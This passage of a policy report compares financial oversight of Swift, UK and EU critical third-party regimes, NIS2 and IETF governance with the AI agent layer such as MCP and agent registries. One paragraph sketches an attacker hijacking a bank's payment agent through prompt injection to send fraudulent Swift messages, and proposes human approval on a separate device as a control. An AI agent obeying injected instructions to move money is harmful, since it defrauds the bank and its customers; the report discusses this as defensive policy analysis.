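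A designated provider must have a supervisory board separate from its management. At least a third of its members, including the chair, must be independent, and nobody may serve on it for more than 12 years. If the provider breaks the rules, the central bank can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover, or more if it profited from the breach. The central bank can also replace the provider's directors and, if necessary, appoint temporary administrators to run the company.

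The National Bank of Belgium expected to designate Swift during 2026, and Swift had already begun to reorganise. Its shareholders approved a new supervisory board in June, subject to final regulatory approval, according to Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026). Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board* reported in October that the board has a chair, four independent directors and ten directors from shareholders. If the chair is also independent, independent directors make up exactly one third of the board, which is the minimum.

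Only the National Bank of Belgium can enforce the law, so the other central banks must still rely on persuasion. If the Federal Reserve wanted Swift to make a change that the Belgian authorities thought unnecessary, it would have to convince either those authorities or Swift.

#### Which parts of the PFMI the law uses

The bill's drafters had to decide which of the 24 principles make sense for a company that carries messages. They chose nine, which cover:

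- legal basis
- governance
- overall risk management
- general business risk
- investment risk
- operational risk
- access
- communication standards
- disclosure

They left out the principles on credit, margin, members' defaults and final settlement, because a messaging company has little or no such risk.

These duties are close to those that would suit an agent registry, and they show that a legislature can apply the PFMI selectively. Van den Heuvel hoped that the bill would serve as a blueprint for other efforts to make oversight expectations binding. The bill also avoids a limitation of Title VIII in the United States, which covers only utilities that transfer, clear or settle transactions. Belgium's definition covers services that let financial entities and public authorities exchange messages about transactions, even if the provider never handles the money.

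The billion-message threshold would suit agents less well. It counts messages instead of their value, so a network for very small payments could qualify. If each purchase took four messages, about 685,000 purchases a day would be enough. But the threshold uses a three-year average, which reacts slowly to fast growth. Suppose a service carries 100 million messages in its first year and quadruples its volume each year after. In its third year it carries 1.6 billion, but its average is 700 million. It would exceed the threshold only after its fourth year, when it had carried 6.4 billion, and the notice period would add at least six months. A law for agent services would do better to use the latest year's figure.

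### How far the parallel with agent protocols goes

Like Swift, the agent layer has other organisations depending on it and can carry valid-looking messages from computers that an attacker controls. Swift's experience suggests that the operator of a shared layer cannot ignore the security of its users, even if its own systems work perfectly.

Swift can enforce security requirements because it is one company, knows all its users and runs the network between them. It can require each user to send an attestation, see who has not sent one and tell that user's supervisor. In the extreme case, it can disconnect a user, as it did with seven Russian banks in March 2022 when EU sanctions required it. MCP has no members and no central network. Its maintainers can write a security requirement into the specification, but they would not know which companies had ignored it and could not disconnect them.

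| | Swift | MCP | A hosted agent registry | An AP2 credential provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | One company | Nobody runs a central network | Its operator | The provider |
| Knows its users | Yes | No | Publishers, but not everyone who copies its data | Its own customers |
| Messages pass through it | Yes | No | Only lookups | Payment mandates |
| Can shut out a dangerous user | Yes | No | Can remove a listing, but direct connections still work | Yes, for its own customers |

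The parallel therefore fits some operated services much better than it fits MCP. A large credential provider could run something like the Customer Security Programme by refusing mandates from shopping agents whose makers had not passed a security assessment. A registry could require the same assessment of publishers whose tools move money. Neither would reach as far as Swift does, because a rejected agent could turn to another provider, and a rejected publisher could still give out its server's address. Competition limits what any one operator can demand, unless several adopt the same requirements or an authority imposes them on all.

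Central banks also distinguish between standards and services when they oversee Swift. In March 2023 Swift began to move cross-border payments from its older message format to ISO 20022, an open standard that other networks also use. It planned for both formats to work for 32 months and built a platform to help banks that were late. The overseers followed Swift's planning, risk assessment and communication with users during the migration, but they did not supervise the standard itself. MCP's rules require features marked for removal to remain for at least twelve months, but nobody can set a deadline for every server to change.

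The two layers would also meet if a bank let an agent prepare and send Swift messages. An attacker who hijacked the agent with a prompt injection would be in much the same position as the thieves in Bangladesh, without having to steal a password. The bank would already be subject to the Customer Security Programme, and the overseers already take part in the programme's annual review. The overseers could propose a control requiring a person to approve an agent's payment message above a set amount, using a separate device that the agent cannot operate. Swift could introduce the control as advice and make it mandatory a year or two later, and no central bank would need authority over MCP.

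## Cloud providers as critical third parties in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Swift works almost entirely for financial customers, but banks also depend on technology companies that serve many other industries. The UK and the EU now oversee some of these companies directly. Their laws cover a supplier because financial firms rely on it, whether or not it moves money, so these laws could apply to parts of the agent layer without new legislation.

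### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computers, storage and databases. At 07:48 London time on Monday 20 October 2025, programs could no longer connect to DynamoDB, an AWS database, at the company's data centres in Northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) attributes the disruption to a flaw in the software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system (DNS), which converts names into network addresses.

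One part of this software writes lists of current addresses, and AWS runs three separate copies of another part to apply them, so that the work can continue if one copy fails. That morning, one copy was running far behind the others. It had checked at the start that its list was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true when it applied the list, so it replaced a newer list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the list now in use. The error was possible only because more than one copy was running. It left DynamoDB's name with no addresses, and engineers had to repair the entry by hand.

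Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours because other AWS services relied on DynamoDB. For example, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, this system tried to reconnect to so many servers at once that its attempts timed out before they finished. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Servers already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones until late evening in London.

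The law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) describes the number of financial firms affected by the outage only as "numerous". In Britain, customers of Lloyds Bank, Halifax and Bank of Scotland reported problems, as did users of the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. No bank failed because of the outage, but it disrupted many competitors on the same morning, and none of them could fix the cause.

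Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But some customers outside Virginia could not sign in to AWS's management website, and others could not query their data, because those functions relied on systems in Virginia. So a bank that kept all its data in London could still have had trouble.

### The UK test for a critical third party

UK regulators have long told banks how to manage their suppliers, but they could not give orders to most of them. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, began monitoring banks' dependence on suppliers in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that financial stability was at risk without more direct oversight. Parliament created the necessary powers in 2023, and the first designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026.

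The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* (2000), as amended, lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party if it provides services to regulated financial firms or market infrastructures. The Treasury must believe that a failure or disruption of those services could threaten "the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how much essential activities depend on the services, and the number and types of firms that use them. The Act sets no numerical thresholds. Unlike Title VIII in the United States, it allows the designation of companies that do not transfer, clear or settle anything.

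The word "confidence" makes this test broad. The Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024), the final policy issued jointly with the other financial regulators, reports one respondent's objection that confidence has no agreed measure. The regulators kept the word in their rules because they consider a loss of confidence the most likely way for a technical failure to cause financial instability. Banks can sometimes process payments by hand when computers fail, but it is harder to persuade frightened customers not to withdraw their money. This is a good reason to include confidence, although doing so gives the Treasury a lot of discretion.

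The Treasury generally acts on a recommendation from the regulators. According to *The Regulators' approach to the oversight of critical third parties* (Bank of England, 2024), the regulators first assess how many firms use a supplier and how important those firms are. They then consider how a disruption could spread, whether customers could switch in time, and whether the supplier has direct access to customers' data or other assets. *Operational resilience* (Bank of England, 2024) adds common-mode failure, with the example of many firms relying on one AI model whose performance deteriorates. The UK approach is therefore better than Title VIII at covering the ways agent services could cause harm.

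Under HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the supplier usually has three months to respond, and the Treasury generally decides within three months after that. Parliament does not debate or approve the decision. The first four companies are:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

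Two-thirds of British firms rely on these four cloud providers, according to a Treasury finding reported in The Next Web's *The UK just declared Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle 'critical'* (2026). This figure combines all four, so it does not show how many firms would be disrupted if one of them failed.

### What the four providers must do

The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, which is part of the Bank) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) jointly oversee the four providers, under three sets of rules with the same content. Most of the duties apply only to "systemic third party services", those whose failure could threaten the financial system. The deadlines below follow from the *PRA Rulebook* (2024) and the July designation date.

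| Duty | Deadline for the first four providers |
|---|---|
| Assess their own compliance | 13 October 2026, then every year |
| Map the people, technology and suppliers behind each systemic service | 13 July 2027, with regular updates |
| Write an incident playbook and rehearse it with a sample of customers | 13 July 2027, then a rehearsal at least every two years |
| Test severe but plausible scenarios | Regularly |
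| Report serious incidents | As soon as practicable |

In the scenario tests, a provider must check whether it can keep a disruption within a maximum tolerable level. The reconnection problem at AWS would make a good scenario, since engineers had to work out a response while customers waited. But the provider sets the maximum itself. The regulators proposed that providers should take account of the limits banks set for their own services, but dropped this after consultation. A provider could choose a limit of 24 hours even if its largest customers could manage for only 12. But it must tell customers its limit so they can plan for the difference.

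A joint rehearsal could also show whether banks' fallback plans would leave them all waiting for each other's payments, as long as the sample includes banks that pay each other.

Under the UK rules, critical third parties report incidents to regulators and affected customers in three stages. The first report describes what has failed and how long the repair should take, later ones update it, and a final one gives the cause and the likelihood of a recurrence. The UK rules set no deadline in hours, unlike the EU's rules for financial firms. This lets engineers concentrate on repairs, but makes it harder to show that a provider reported late.

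The regulators also removed proposed requirements to disclose security flaws that a provider has not yet fixed, after four respondents warned that attackers might learn of them. That objection is sensible when disclosure is to thousands of customers, but much weaker when it is to three regulators in confidence. Without the requirements, a flaw like Smithery's exposed master credential could go unreported. A provider must still tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told, which could include a flaw that serious.

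The regulators can order a provider to do something or stop doing it, commission expert reviews and, with a warrant, enter its premises. They can also criticise it publicly and restrict or ban the services it provides to financial firms. The Act's chapter on critical third parties provides for no fines. A regulator may impose a ban only if the ban itself would not threaten the financial system, which makes the threat of a ban weaker against the most important providers. A regulator could hardly order every bank to leave AWS next week, but it could stop AWS from signing new financial customers until AWS fixed a problem.

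Angus McFadyen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, described the four companies as "under oversight, not supervision" in the firm's *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. The regulators' powers to give the companies orders go well beyond the persuasion that central banks used with Swift for decades. The regime is lighter than bank supervision mainly because it covers fewer matters. The providers need no licence and face no capital requirements, and the regulators have no say over what they sell to customers outside finance, such as supermarkets.

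### Banks stay responsible for their suppliers

Designation does not relieve a bank of any duty. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) confirms that firms must still vet their suppliers, manage the risks and plan for failures. In a letter quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), the Treasury told a parliamentary committee that designation implies no judgement about the quality or security of a provider's services.

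This rule prevents banks from treating designation as proof that a provider is safe and moving more of their work to the same four companies. But a bank cannot inspect the software that maintains AWS's network addresses and has little power to change it. The regulators therefore place duties on both banks and providers. A provider must give its financial customers its test results, its yearly self-assessment (with sensitive parts removed) and enough other information to manage their risks. JPMorgan Chase asked for this kind of transparency from suppliers of AI agents.

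Only one of the 62 respondents to the consultation challenged the regime's objective, arguing that there was no evidence that these suppliers needed to become more resilient. The regulators had some evidence, because problems at third parties were the leading cause of the operational incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2022 and 2023. But those third parties include small suppliers, so the reports don't show that the largest clouds were unreliable. The better argument for the regime is that an outage at a large cloud would affect many banks at once, even if large clouds fail less often than banks' own data centres.

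### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU designated critical suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) before the UK did so under its own regime. In November 2025 the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities named 19 companies as critical ICT (information and communications technology) third-party providers. They include the European arms of AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group and the telecoms company Orange, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered 'critical' tech providers to financial sector*.

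DORA gives the authorities four criteria:

- the effect on financial services if the provider suffered a large-scale failure, taking into account how many firms use it and the value of their assets
- the importance of those firms to the financial system
- how far they rely on the provider for critical or important functions
- how difficult it would be to replace the provider

Each provider's lead overseer is whichever of the three authorities is responsible for the firms with the most assets among the provider's customers. The Star's *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that the authorities will examine whether providers have the right risk management and governance to keep their services resilient.

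The lead overseer can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes. A provider has 60 days to say it will follow a recommendation or explain why not. If it refuses to hand over information, admit inspectors or report on what it has done, the overseer can charge it a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a provider with annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day, or roughly €500 million over six months.

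These penalties apply when a provider fails to cooperate with the overseer, not when it rejects a recommendation. If the overseer recommends that a cloud company stop running its sign-in system from a single region, and the company refuses because of the cost, the overseer can publish the disagreement. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. UK regulators could order the company to make the change.

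| | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The Treasury | The three EU authorities |
| Which suppliers | Any service to financial firms | ICT services to financial firms |
| First designations | 4 companies, July 2026 | 19 companies, November 2025 |
| Who oversees | Three regulators jointly | One lead overseer per provider |
| Changes to a service | Binding orders | Recommendations |
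| Sanctions | Public criticism, restrictions and bans | Daily penalties for not cooperating, and orders to banks to stop using the service |
| Foreign providers | Need a UK address for documents | Need an EU subsidiary within 12 months |

The UK law is broader than the EU's, but the Treasury has used it more selectively. UK regulators and EU authorities have agreed to share information, which should spare AWS, Google and Microsoft some duplicate work.

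### Three agent services under both regimes

Suppose the AI agents of 30 banks look up suppliers' payment details in a shared registry before paying them. Whether the UK or EU regime covers the registry depends on who runs it.

If one of the four designated cloud companies runs an agent registry, both regimes already cover it to some extent. In the UK, the company must be open with regulators about every service it provides to financial firms. The regulators can also demand information about a service that is not yet systemic but could become so through rapid adoption. The duties on testing, mapping and playbooks would apply once the regulators identified the registry as systemic, without a new Treasury designation. In the EU, the lead overseer could examine the registry as one of the provider's ICT services, although DORA requires the overseer to concentrate on services that support critical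 or important functions.

The Treasury designated Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, not the whole Amazon group. If an American company in the group ran the registry and contracted with banks directly, UK regulators could demand information from it, but they could not enforce their rules against it unless the Treasury designated it too.

A registry run by a start-up is not covered now, but either regime could cover it later because neither law sets a minimum size for a supplier. The Treasury would have a good case for designating the registry if 30 banks relied on it to send billions of pounds to the right accounts each day and could not quickly switch. Its failure would hardly threaten the financial system if the banks used it only to find calendar tools.

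The main difficulty would be the time the process takes. The Treasury expects a designation to take about six months from the regulators' recommendation, and a provider then has 12 months to produce its map and playbook. The two steps together would take about 18 months, whereas downloads of MCP's main libraries quadrupled in the first seven months of 2026. The regulators say they will monitor suppliers that might qualify later, so they could start gathering evidence before the registry became essential.

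The UK regulators might not notice in time that a registry has become critical, however. From March 2027, UK financial firms must submit yearly registers of their material third-party arrangements, which will help the regulators find candidates for designation as critical third parties. But a bank's staff may not think to list a free public registry that its agents query without a contract. The regulators could ask banks to record the services their agents call, including free ones.

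A start-up might rent its machines from AWS, but AWS's designation would not make the start-up safe. UK rules do not expect a cloud provider to take over responsibilities that clearly belong to its customers. Closer oversight of Smithery's cloud supplier would probably not have protected Smithery's credential. For now, the 30 banks would have to check the start-up's security themselves.

A specification held by a foundation, such as MCP, has no provider to designate, because nobody runs it as a service for banks. The UK regulators interpret "service" broadly, but rules on outages and recovery still fit a published document poorly. The official MCP registry is a running service, so it is in much the same position as the start-up's registry.

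The UK rules could still affect MCP's shared code through the companies that use it. The regulators list open-source software among the resources that a provider may need to map. If Microsoft built a systemic service on an MCP library, it would have to identify any serious risk from the library and test updates before using them. It would also have to take reasonable steps to make essential suppliers cooperate with regulators. The foundation might cooperate, because Microsoft is one of its platinum members. But a bank that installed the library directly would benefit from Microsoft's tests only if Microsoft also got the flaws fixed in the shared version.

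Four of the Agentic AI Foundation's eight platinum members (AWS, Bloomberg, Google and Microsoft) now have European companies under DORA oversight. This gives the EU authorities regular contact with these four members, but no power over how they vote in the foundation.

### The Treasury Committee's call to designate AI companies

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services in January 2026. It recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first designation decisions by that deadline, but it did not promise that they would include AI companies.

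The July designations met the deadline for cloud providers but included no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed them and said there "may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms, a milder position than the committee took in January. The Treasury told the committee that it expected to designate more suppliers but intended to cover only a small number. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* notes that the law sets no maximum. Keir Starmer's government, which made these decisions, has since left office, so its successor will determine how quickly the list grows.

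The committee is right that AI models can be a shared weakness. The Mills Review, an independent study commissioned by the FCA, predicts that much critical financial infrastructure will run on AI by 2030. The existing designations would only partly protect banks against a faulty model. A bank that buys access to a model through a designated cloud provider may benefit from the provider's duties, but those duties would not necessarily apply to the company that trained the model.

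It makes sense to wait before designating a model provider until banks use its model for essential work that they could not quickly do another way, because the law requires a threat to the financial system, which heavy use alone does not prove. Meanwhile, regulators could measure how long banks would need to switch models. Designating Anthropic would cover its model service and perhaps the connectors it runs for banks, but it would not bring MCP under oversight, because Anthropic no longer owns the protocol.

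Canada is considering similar powers. *FIFAI II*, a report by the Canadian bank supervisor OSFI and its partners, describes an October 2025 workshop for more than 50 experts. Of the participants, 52% chose legislation on AI suppliers as one of the two best ways to reduce third-party risk, while only 4% chose mandatory incident reporting. Participants also recommended the UK regime as a model and discussed calling some AI infrastructure "systemically important". These were the views of a small invited group. The low support for incident reporting is surprising, because a supervisor needs to know about failures before it can decide which suppliers are critical.

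### Failures in hospitals and public services

The AWS outage also disrupted services that have little to do with banking. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours and that the UK tax authority's website had problems. Neither regime would designate a provider because of such harm unless it also threatened financial services.

Suppose 200 hospitals use agents that order medicines through one registry, and they receive the wrong drugs because of false entries. If the registry has no financial customers, the UK Treasury cannot designate it as a critical third party. If it also serves a few banks, the Treasury can consider how essential its services are to the wider economy, but can designate it only if it also finds a threat to the financial system.

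Hospitals often use the same data centres and software as banks, so they may benefit when a designated provider makes its systems more reliable. But financial regulators have no mandate to check whether the provider's recovery plans work for hospitals. During an outage, regulators would also have good reason to press for payments to be restored first, even if a hospital's need was more urgent.

Other laws can fill part of this gap. A UK government policy paper on cyber security describes a separate power for regulators to designate critical suppliers. The regulators would have to consult the supplier and coordinate with each other, and a designated supplier would have to meet statutory security requirements. A health regulator with such a power could act on a danger to patients without showing a danger to banks. In the EU, separate cybersecurity rules already cover domain name services, whoever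 uses them.

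## Internet protocols and domain name registries: essential systems without a financial-style supervisor

Banks, cloud providers and MCP servers all depend on the internet's core protocols, which include TCP/IP for carrying data, HTTPS for encrypting web traffic and the domain name system (DNS) for finding addresses. A single faulty DNS entry started the AWS outage of October 2025. Yet no authority supervises these protocols as market infrastructure, and the internet has kept working for more than forty years. The internet is the best counterexample to the idea that a system needs a supervisor once everybody depends on it.

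TCP/IP is a clearer counterexample than DNS, because DNS also has operators. Suppose the Manchester traveller's agent opens a Lisbon hotel's website, whose domain name ends in .pt. A resolver, usually run by the traveller's internet provider, looks up the address. If it has no recent answer stored, it queries a root server to find the servers for .pt. It then queries the .pt registry's servers to find the servers that hold the hotel's records, and gets the address from those.

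### How the IETF makes decisions

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, maintains most of these protocols. It has no members, and governments have no formal role in it. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list. In 2025, the IETF counted 8,590 participants and 138 active working groups.

An IETF standard begins as a draft, which anyone can submit. Working groups adopt about a fifth of drafts, and about three-quarters of those become RFCs, the documents in which the IETF publishes its standards. Working groups decide by "rough consensus". Their chairs judge whether the group broadly agrees and has dealt with the objections; they do not count votes. At meetings, chairs often gauge support by asking people to hum for or against a proposal. A steering group gives final approval, but use of the standard is voluntary.

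*RFC 8713* (Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood) sets out how a nominating committee fills the leadership posts. The committee's chair draws its ten voting members at random from volunteers who have attended at least three of the last five IETF meetings. No more than two can have the same employer. Each year the committee reviews about half the seats on the steering group and the architecture board, which sets long-term technical direction. Most terms last two years, and a separate body must confirm each choice.

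The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows how the draw works. The chair entered lottery results from New Zealand, the United States, Europe and Australia into a public formula that picked names from a list of 168 volunteers. Anyone could repeat the calculation. Five of the first 13 people picked were Huawei employees, and the chair skipped three of them because two of their colleagues already had seats, the most allowed from one company. Without that limit, Huawei employees would have had four of the ten votes.

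Participants can also remove a leader before the term ends. Twenty people who qualify for the nominating committee must sign a petition that gives reasons, and again no more than two can share an employer. The president of the Internet Society, a related nonprofit, then appoints someone to chair a recall committee but may not judge the petition. The other voting members come from a new random draw, and removal takes three-quarters of the votes cast. MCP has no similar process for removing its lead maintainers, who hold their posts for life.

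### Corporate influence at the IETF

Large companies have far more influence than anyone else, despite the open rules. *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan et al., 2021) found that ten companies employed 35.4% of RFC authors in 2020, up from 25.6% in 2001. Cisco accounted for about 12%, Huawei for 7.1% and Google for 3.8%. The increase may be partly an artefact, because the study seems to follow the same ten companies throughout. Google does not appear in the data until 2006, so the ten largest employers in 2001 probably accounted for more than 25.6%.

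In *The Web We Weave*, Khare, Karan and colleagues used public emails to measure each participant's influence by how much they connect the others. The most influential tenth sent about 44% of the emails. Each year from 2010 to 2019, they also wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts. Of the 915 most influential draft authors in 2015–2019, about 28% worked for the network equipment makers Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson or Juniper. Drafts with a Cisco author were more likely to be adopted, perhaps only because Cisco's staff know the process well.

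The IETF has nevertheless become less dependent on its core participants. In 2000–2004, removing the most influential 5% would have cut the largest connected group of correspondents by more than half. By 2015–2019, the same reduction would have required removing about 15%. However, *Two decades of IETF affiliations* (Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues, 2025), which followed 6,940 organisations from 2001 to 2023, found that the diversity of participants' employers grew at first, then levelled off or declined.

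Participants have doubts about corporate influence. In a survey by the IETF (2026), 64% of the community worked for companies. The statement that people in working groups contribute as individuals, not for their employers, scored 3.39, apparently out of five, the lowest of any statement about working groups for the fourth year in a row. Respondents were happier with how groups reach rough consensus, which scored 4.10. Replies came from only about 3% of the addresses that received the survey, so committed participants are probably overrepresented.

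Nottingham (2026) argues in *The Power of 'No' in Internet Standards* that powerful companies cannot set standards as they please, because competitors, technical experts and civil society groups scrutinise their proposals. Cath (2026), in *Send Conservatively, Accept Liberally*, draws on fieldwork at the IETF to argue that its culture makes it less open, even though it formally excludes no one. Both can be true. Cisco would struggle to push through a standard that Huawei and Google opposed, but a charity that cannot pay an engineer to read hundreds of emails may never get to object. Survey respondents named the time needed for reading as the most common obstacle to taking part.

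The process is also slow. McQuistin and colleagues found that the median time from first draft to RFC rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. If somebody had submitted MCP to the IETF when it was released about two years ago, it would typically still be more than a year from becoming an RFC.

### Why web encryption took so long

Early designers of the internet expected a small community of researchers who trusted each other. In 1989, Steve Bellovin publicly described how attackers could fake the source address of a packet and impersonate a trusted computer. HTTP, the web's basic protocol, still had no encryption when the IETF published it in 1996. Anyone on the route between a guest and a hotel's website could read the guest's messages or change the page.

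Netscape, an early browser company, developed a way to encrypt web connections before the IETF published its own version in 1999 and the HTTPS standard in 2000. But according to Bucknall and colleagues, websites used HTTPS mainly for payments, where card industry rules required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default, and most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all.

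The main obstacle to adopting HTTPS was that websites paid for encryption while their visitors got most of the benefit. To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a signed file that helps browsers check that they have reached the right site. Certificates cost money and were hard to install. Suppose a small hotel would have spent £250 on a certificate and a technician, saved itself £50 of trouble, and spared its guests £400 of harm. The total benefit would have been £450, but the hotel would have lost £200.

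Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with making HTTPS widespread:

- Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, began to issue free certificates and automate their installation.
- Browsers began to warn visitors about unencrypted sites.
- The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

For the hotel, either a free certificate that takes £20 of staff time to install or a browser warning that would otherwise scare away £300 of bookings would make encryption worthwhile. The federal mandate did not apply to the hotel, though it probably gave suppliers a reason to make HTTPS easier. Bucknall and colleagues do not separate the effects of free certificates, browser warnings and the mandate, but browser makers plausibly had the most influence, because a few companies could change the incentives of almost every website at once.

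### Domain name and routing security

Other security improvements have spread even more slowly. Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) adds signatures to DNS records so that resolvers can detect forged answers. Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) helps networks check who may announce routes to a block of internet addresses. Without these checks, a network can divert traffic by announcing addresses that belong to someone else.

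| Improvement | What it helps prevent | Adoption | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Reading or changing web traffic | Default on half of the most popular sites in 2017, widespread since | Each website |
| DNSSEC | Forged domain name answers | Under 10%, two decades after its introduction in 2005 | Domain holders sign, and resolvers check |
| RPKI | False claims to internet addresses | About 50%, reached only recently | Address holders register, and other networks check |

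DNSSEC and RPKI are harder to spread because each needs two groups to act. Suppose domain holders sign 5% of domains, and 40% of lookups go through a resolver that checks signatures. If people look up signed and unsigned domains equally often, DNSSEC protects only 2% of lookups. Domain holders and resolver operators therefore each gain little by acting before the other group does, and no browser warns visitors about unsigned domains.

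Even a good standards body cannot ensure that its standards are widely adopted. Digital Watch's *Internet Standards and Frontier Technologies* (2026) reports that Peter Thomassen argued at a May 2026 discussion that bodies such as the IETF generally work well, but that many technologies are too complex for broad adoption without further support. DNSSEC and RPKI both came through the IETF's open process, but that did not persuade enough network operators to spend money on them.

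### What the EU's NIS2 directive regulates

EU law regulates many of the organisations that run DNS, though it does not supervise the protocol itself. NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, applies to registries for top-level domains such as .pt and to DNS service providers. *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* defines those providers as organisations that run resolvers for the public or answer queries about other people's domains.

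CircleID's *Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive and the DNS Industry* (2023) notes that both groups count as essential entities whatever their size. They must manage cybersecurity risks and report incidents to authorities, according to *EU NIS2 Directive*, a guide to the duties of registries and registrars. CircleID's *NIS2 Presentation 20 May 2024* (2024) explains that providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU if they offer services there. This gives national authorities someone to contact even when the servers are abroad.

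Under NIS2, unlike in financial supervision, an authority does not first have to show that a particular registry is systemically important, because the directive covers the whole category. The duties are also narrower. NIS2 concentrates on security, while a payment system has to hold six months of operating expenses and meet detailed rules on settlement.

#### The exemption for root servers

NIS2 excludes the root servers, although they are at the top of the domain name system. An earlier draft covered their operators, as the Internet Society's *NIS2* noted in its comments on the proposal. *Dear EU*, an essay opposing the draft, explains that nonprofits or public bodies run most of the more than 1,300 root servers worldwide, and that the draft would have applied to root server operators wherever they were based.

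The number of root servers is a good reason for the exemption. If one fails, a resolver can ask another or reuse answers it has already stored. Another reason is that the draft would have covered operators such as NASA and the US Army, which would hardly accept inspections by an EU authority. If the EU could give them orders, other governments could claim the same right, and the operators might receive contradictory orders.

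The exemption also had supporters with a stake in it. RIPE NCC (2022), which allocates internet addresses in Europe, wrote that it and Netnod, a Swedish nonprofit, had actively pushed for the exemption. Both run root servers. Their argument is convincing for outages but weaker for false information, because all the root servers publish the same list of top-level registries and extra servers would only spread a mistake in it. Inspecting each server would not prevent such a mistake either, because it would arise when the list is prepared.

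#### Would the same approach suit agent registries?

NIS2's rules for DNS do not cover a registry of MCP servers or AI agents, because such a registry does not answer domain name queries. The rules still protect these registries indirectly, because better security at domain registries makes domains harder to hijack. The official MCP registry ties many names to domains, so someone who hijacked an airline's domain could also publish a fake server under the airline's name.

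EU legislators could extend NIS2 to agent registries by adding a category, which would be simpler than stretching the legal definition of a payment system. But they should not copy the rule that covers top-level domain registries of any size. That rule makes sense for domains because only one registry can run .pt, and the owner of a .pt name cannot use another registry for it. A developer can list the same MCP server in several agent registries, so one with fifty users lacks the monopoly that justifies regulating even a small domain registry.

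### The case for early security and accountable governance

Bucknall and colleagues draw two conclusions from this history. The first is that MCP's developers should build in security before the protocol becomes too widespread to change. Each new server may need updating if security is added later. MCP has the same network effects as the internet's protocols but has grown much faster, reaching more than 70,000 possible servers in about 15 months. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

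Many developers failed to secure dynamic client registration, but MCP's login rules still allow it because existing software depends on it. OX Security's proposal to restrict how MCP starts local programs would have been more disruptive. Bucknall and colleagues note that it would have stopped every existing local server from launching in the usual way until the server's author published a new description file.

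Bucknall and colleagues then suggest that policymakers treat the internet's difficulties as a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. This goes too far, because a few companies make the most popular MCP hosts and can update them within days, and coding agents can rewrite old servers much more cheaply than network engineers could replace equipment in 2005. Bucknall and colleagues also say that they have not shown that MCP has a security deficit yet. On the other hand, HTTPS was a working solution that sites only had to adopt, while nobody has a reliable defense against prompt injection, so some of the security that agents need cannot be built in early.

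They also conclude that the people who control an essential protocol should be accountable to those who depend on it. They do not want the Agentic AI Foundation to copy the IETF exactly, and they acknowledge the IETF's problems with corporate influence. They worry that eight companies could block a security feature or favour their own products, and no one outside could remove the people responsible.

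The two conclusions can conflict, since a small group can sometimes impose security improvements faster. For example, on 1 January 1983, ARPANET, the US defence network from which the internet grew, permanently switched off its old protocol and required TCP/IP. Central control and the network's small size made this possible. By contrast, IPv6, the replacement for the internet's older addressing system, still reaches only about half of users 28 years after it was standardised, because nobody can set a date for everyone to switch.

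### Supervision, procurement or better self-government?

Bucknall and colleagues emphasize practical measures more than a supervisor. They suggest providing free tools to scan and certify MCP servers, having the official libraries warn when an agent connects to an unverified server, and having large companies and government agencies require certification for critical servers. These measures closely resemble the free certificates, browser warnings and federal mandate that spread HTTPS.

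This history supports procurement rules most directly. The US government did not need authority over the HTTPS standard to change its own websites, and the card industry had protected payment pages years earlier through its own requirements. A health service could similarly refuse to buy agents that connect to uncertified servers. But such rules can protect buyers' own transactions while doing little for anyone else's. In the card industry's case, most of the web stayed unencrypted for well over a decade while payment pages were secure.

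The case for better self-government as a way to improve security is weaker. The IETF had accountable leaders and a finished HTTPS standard, but adoption still stalled because of costs and incentives. Accountability would matter more at MCP while its specification still lacks important security features, because MCP's leaders decide whether to add them. Accountability is also worth having apart from security, because a bank or hospital that depends on a protocol should have some say in it.

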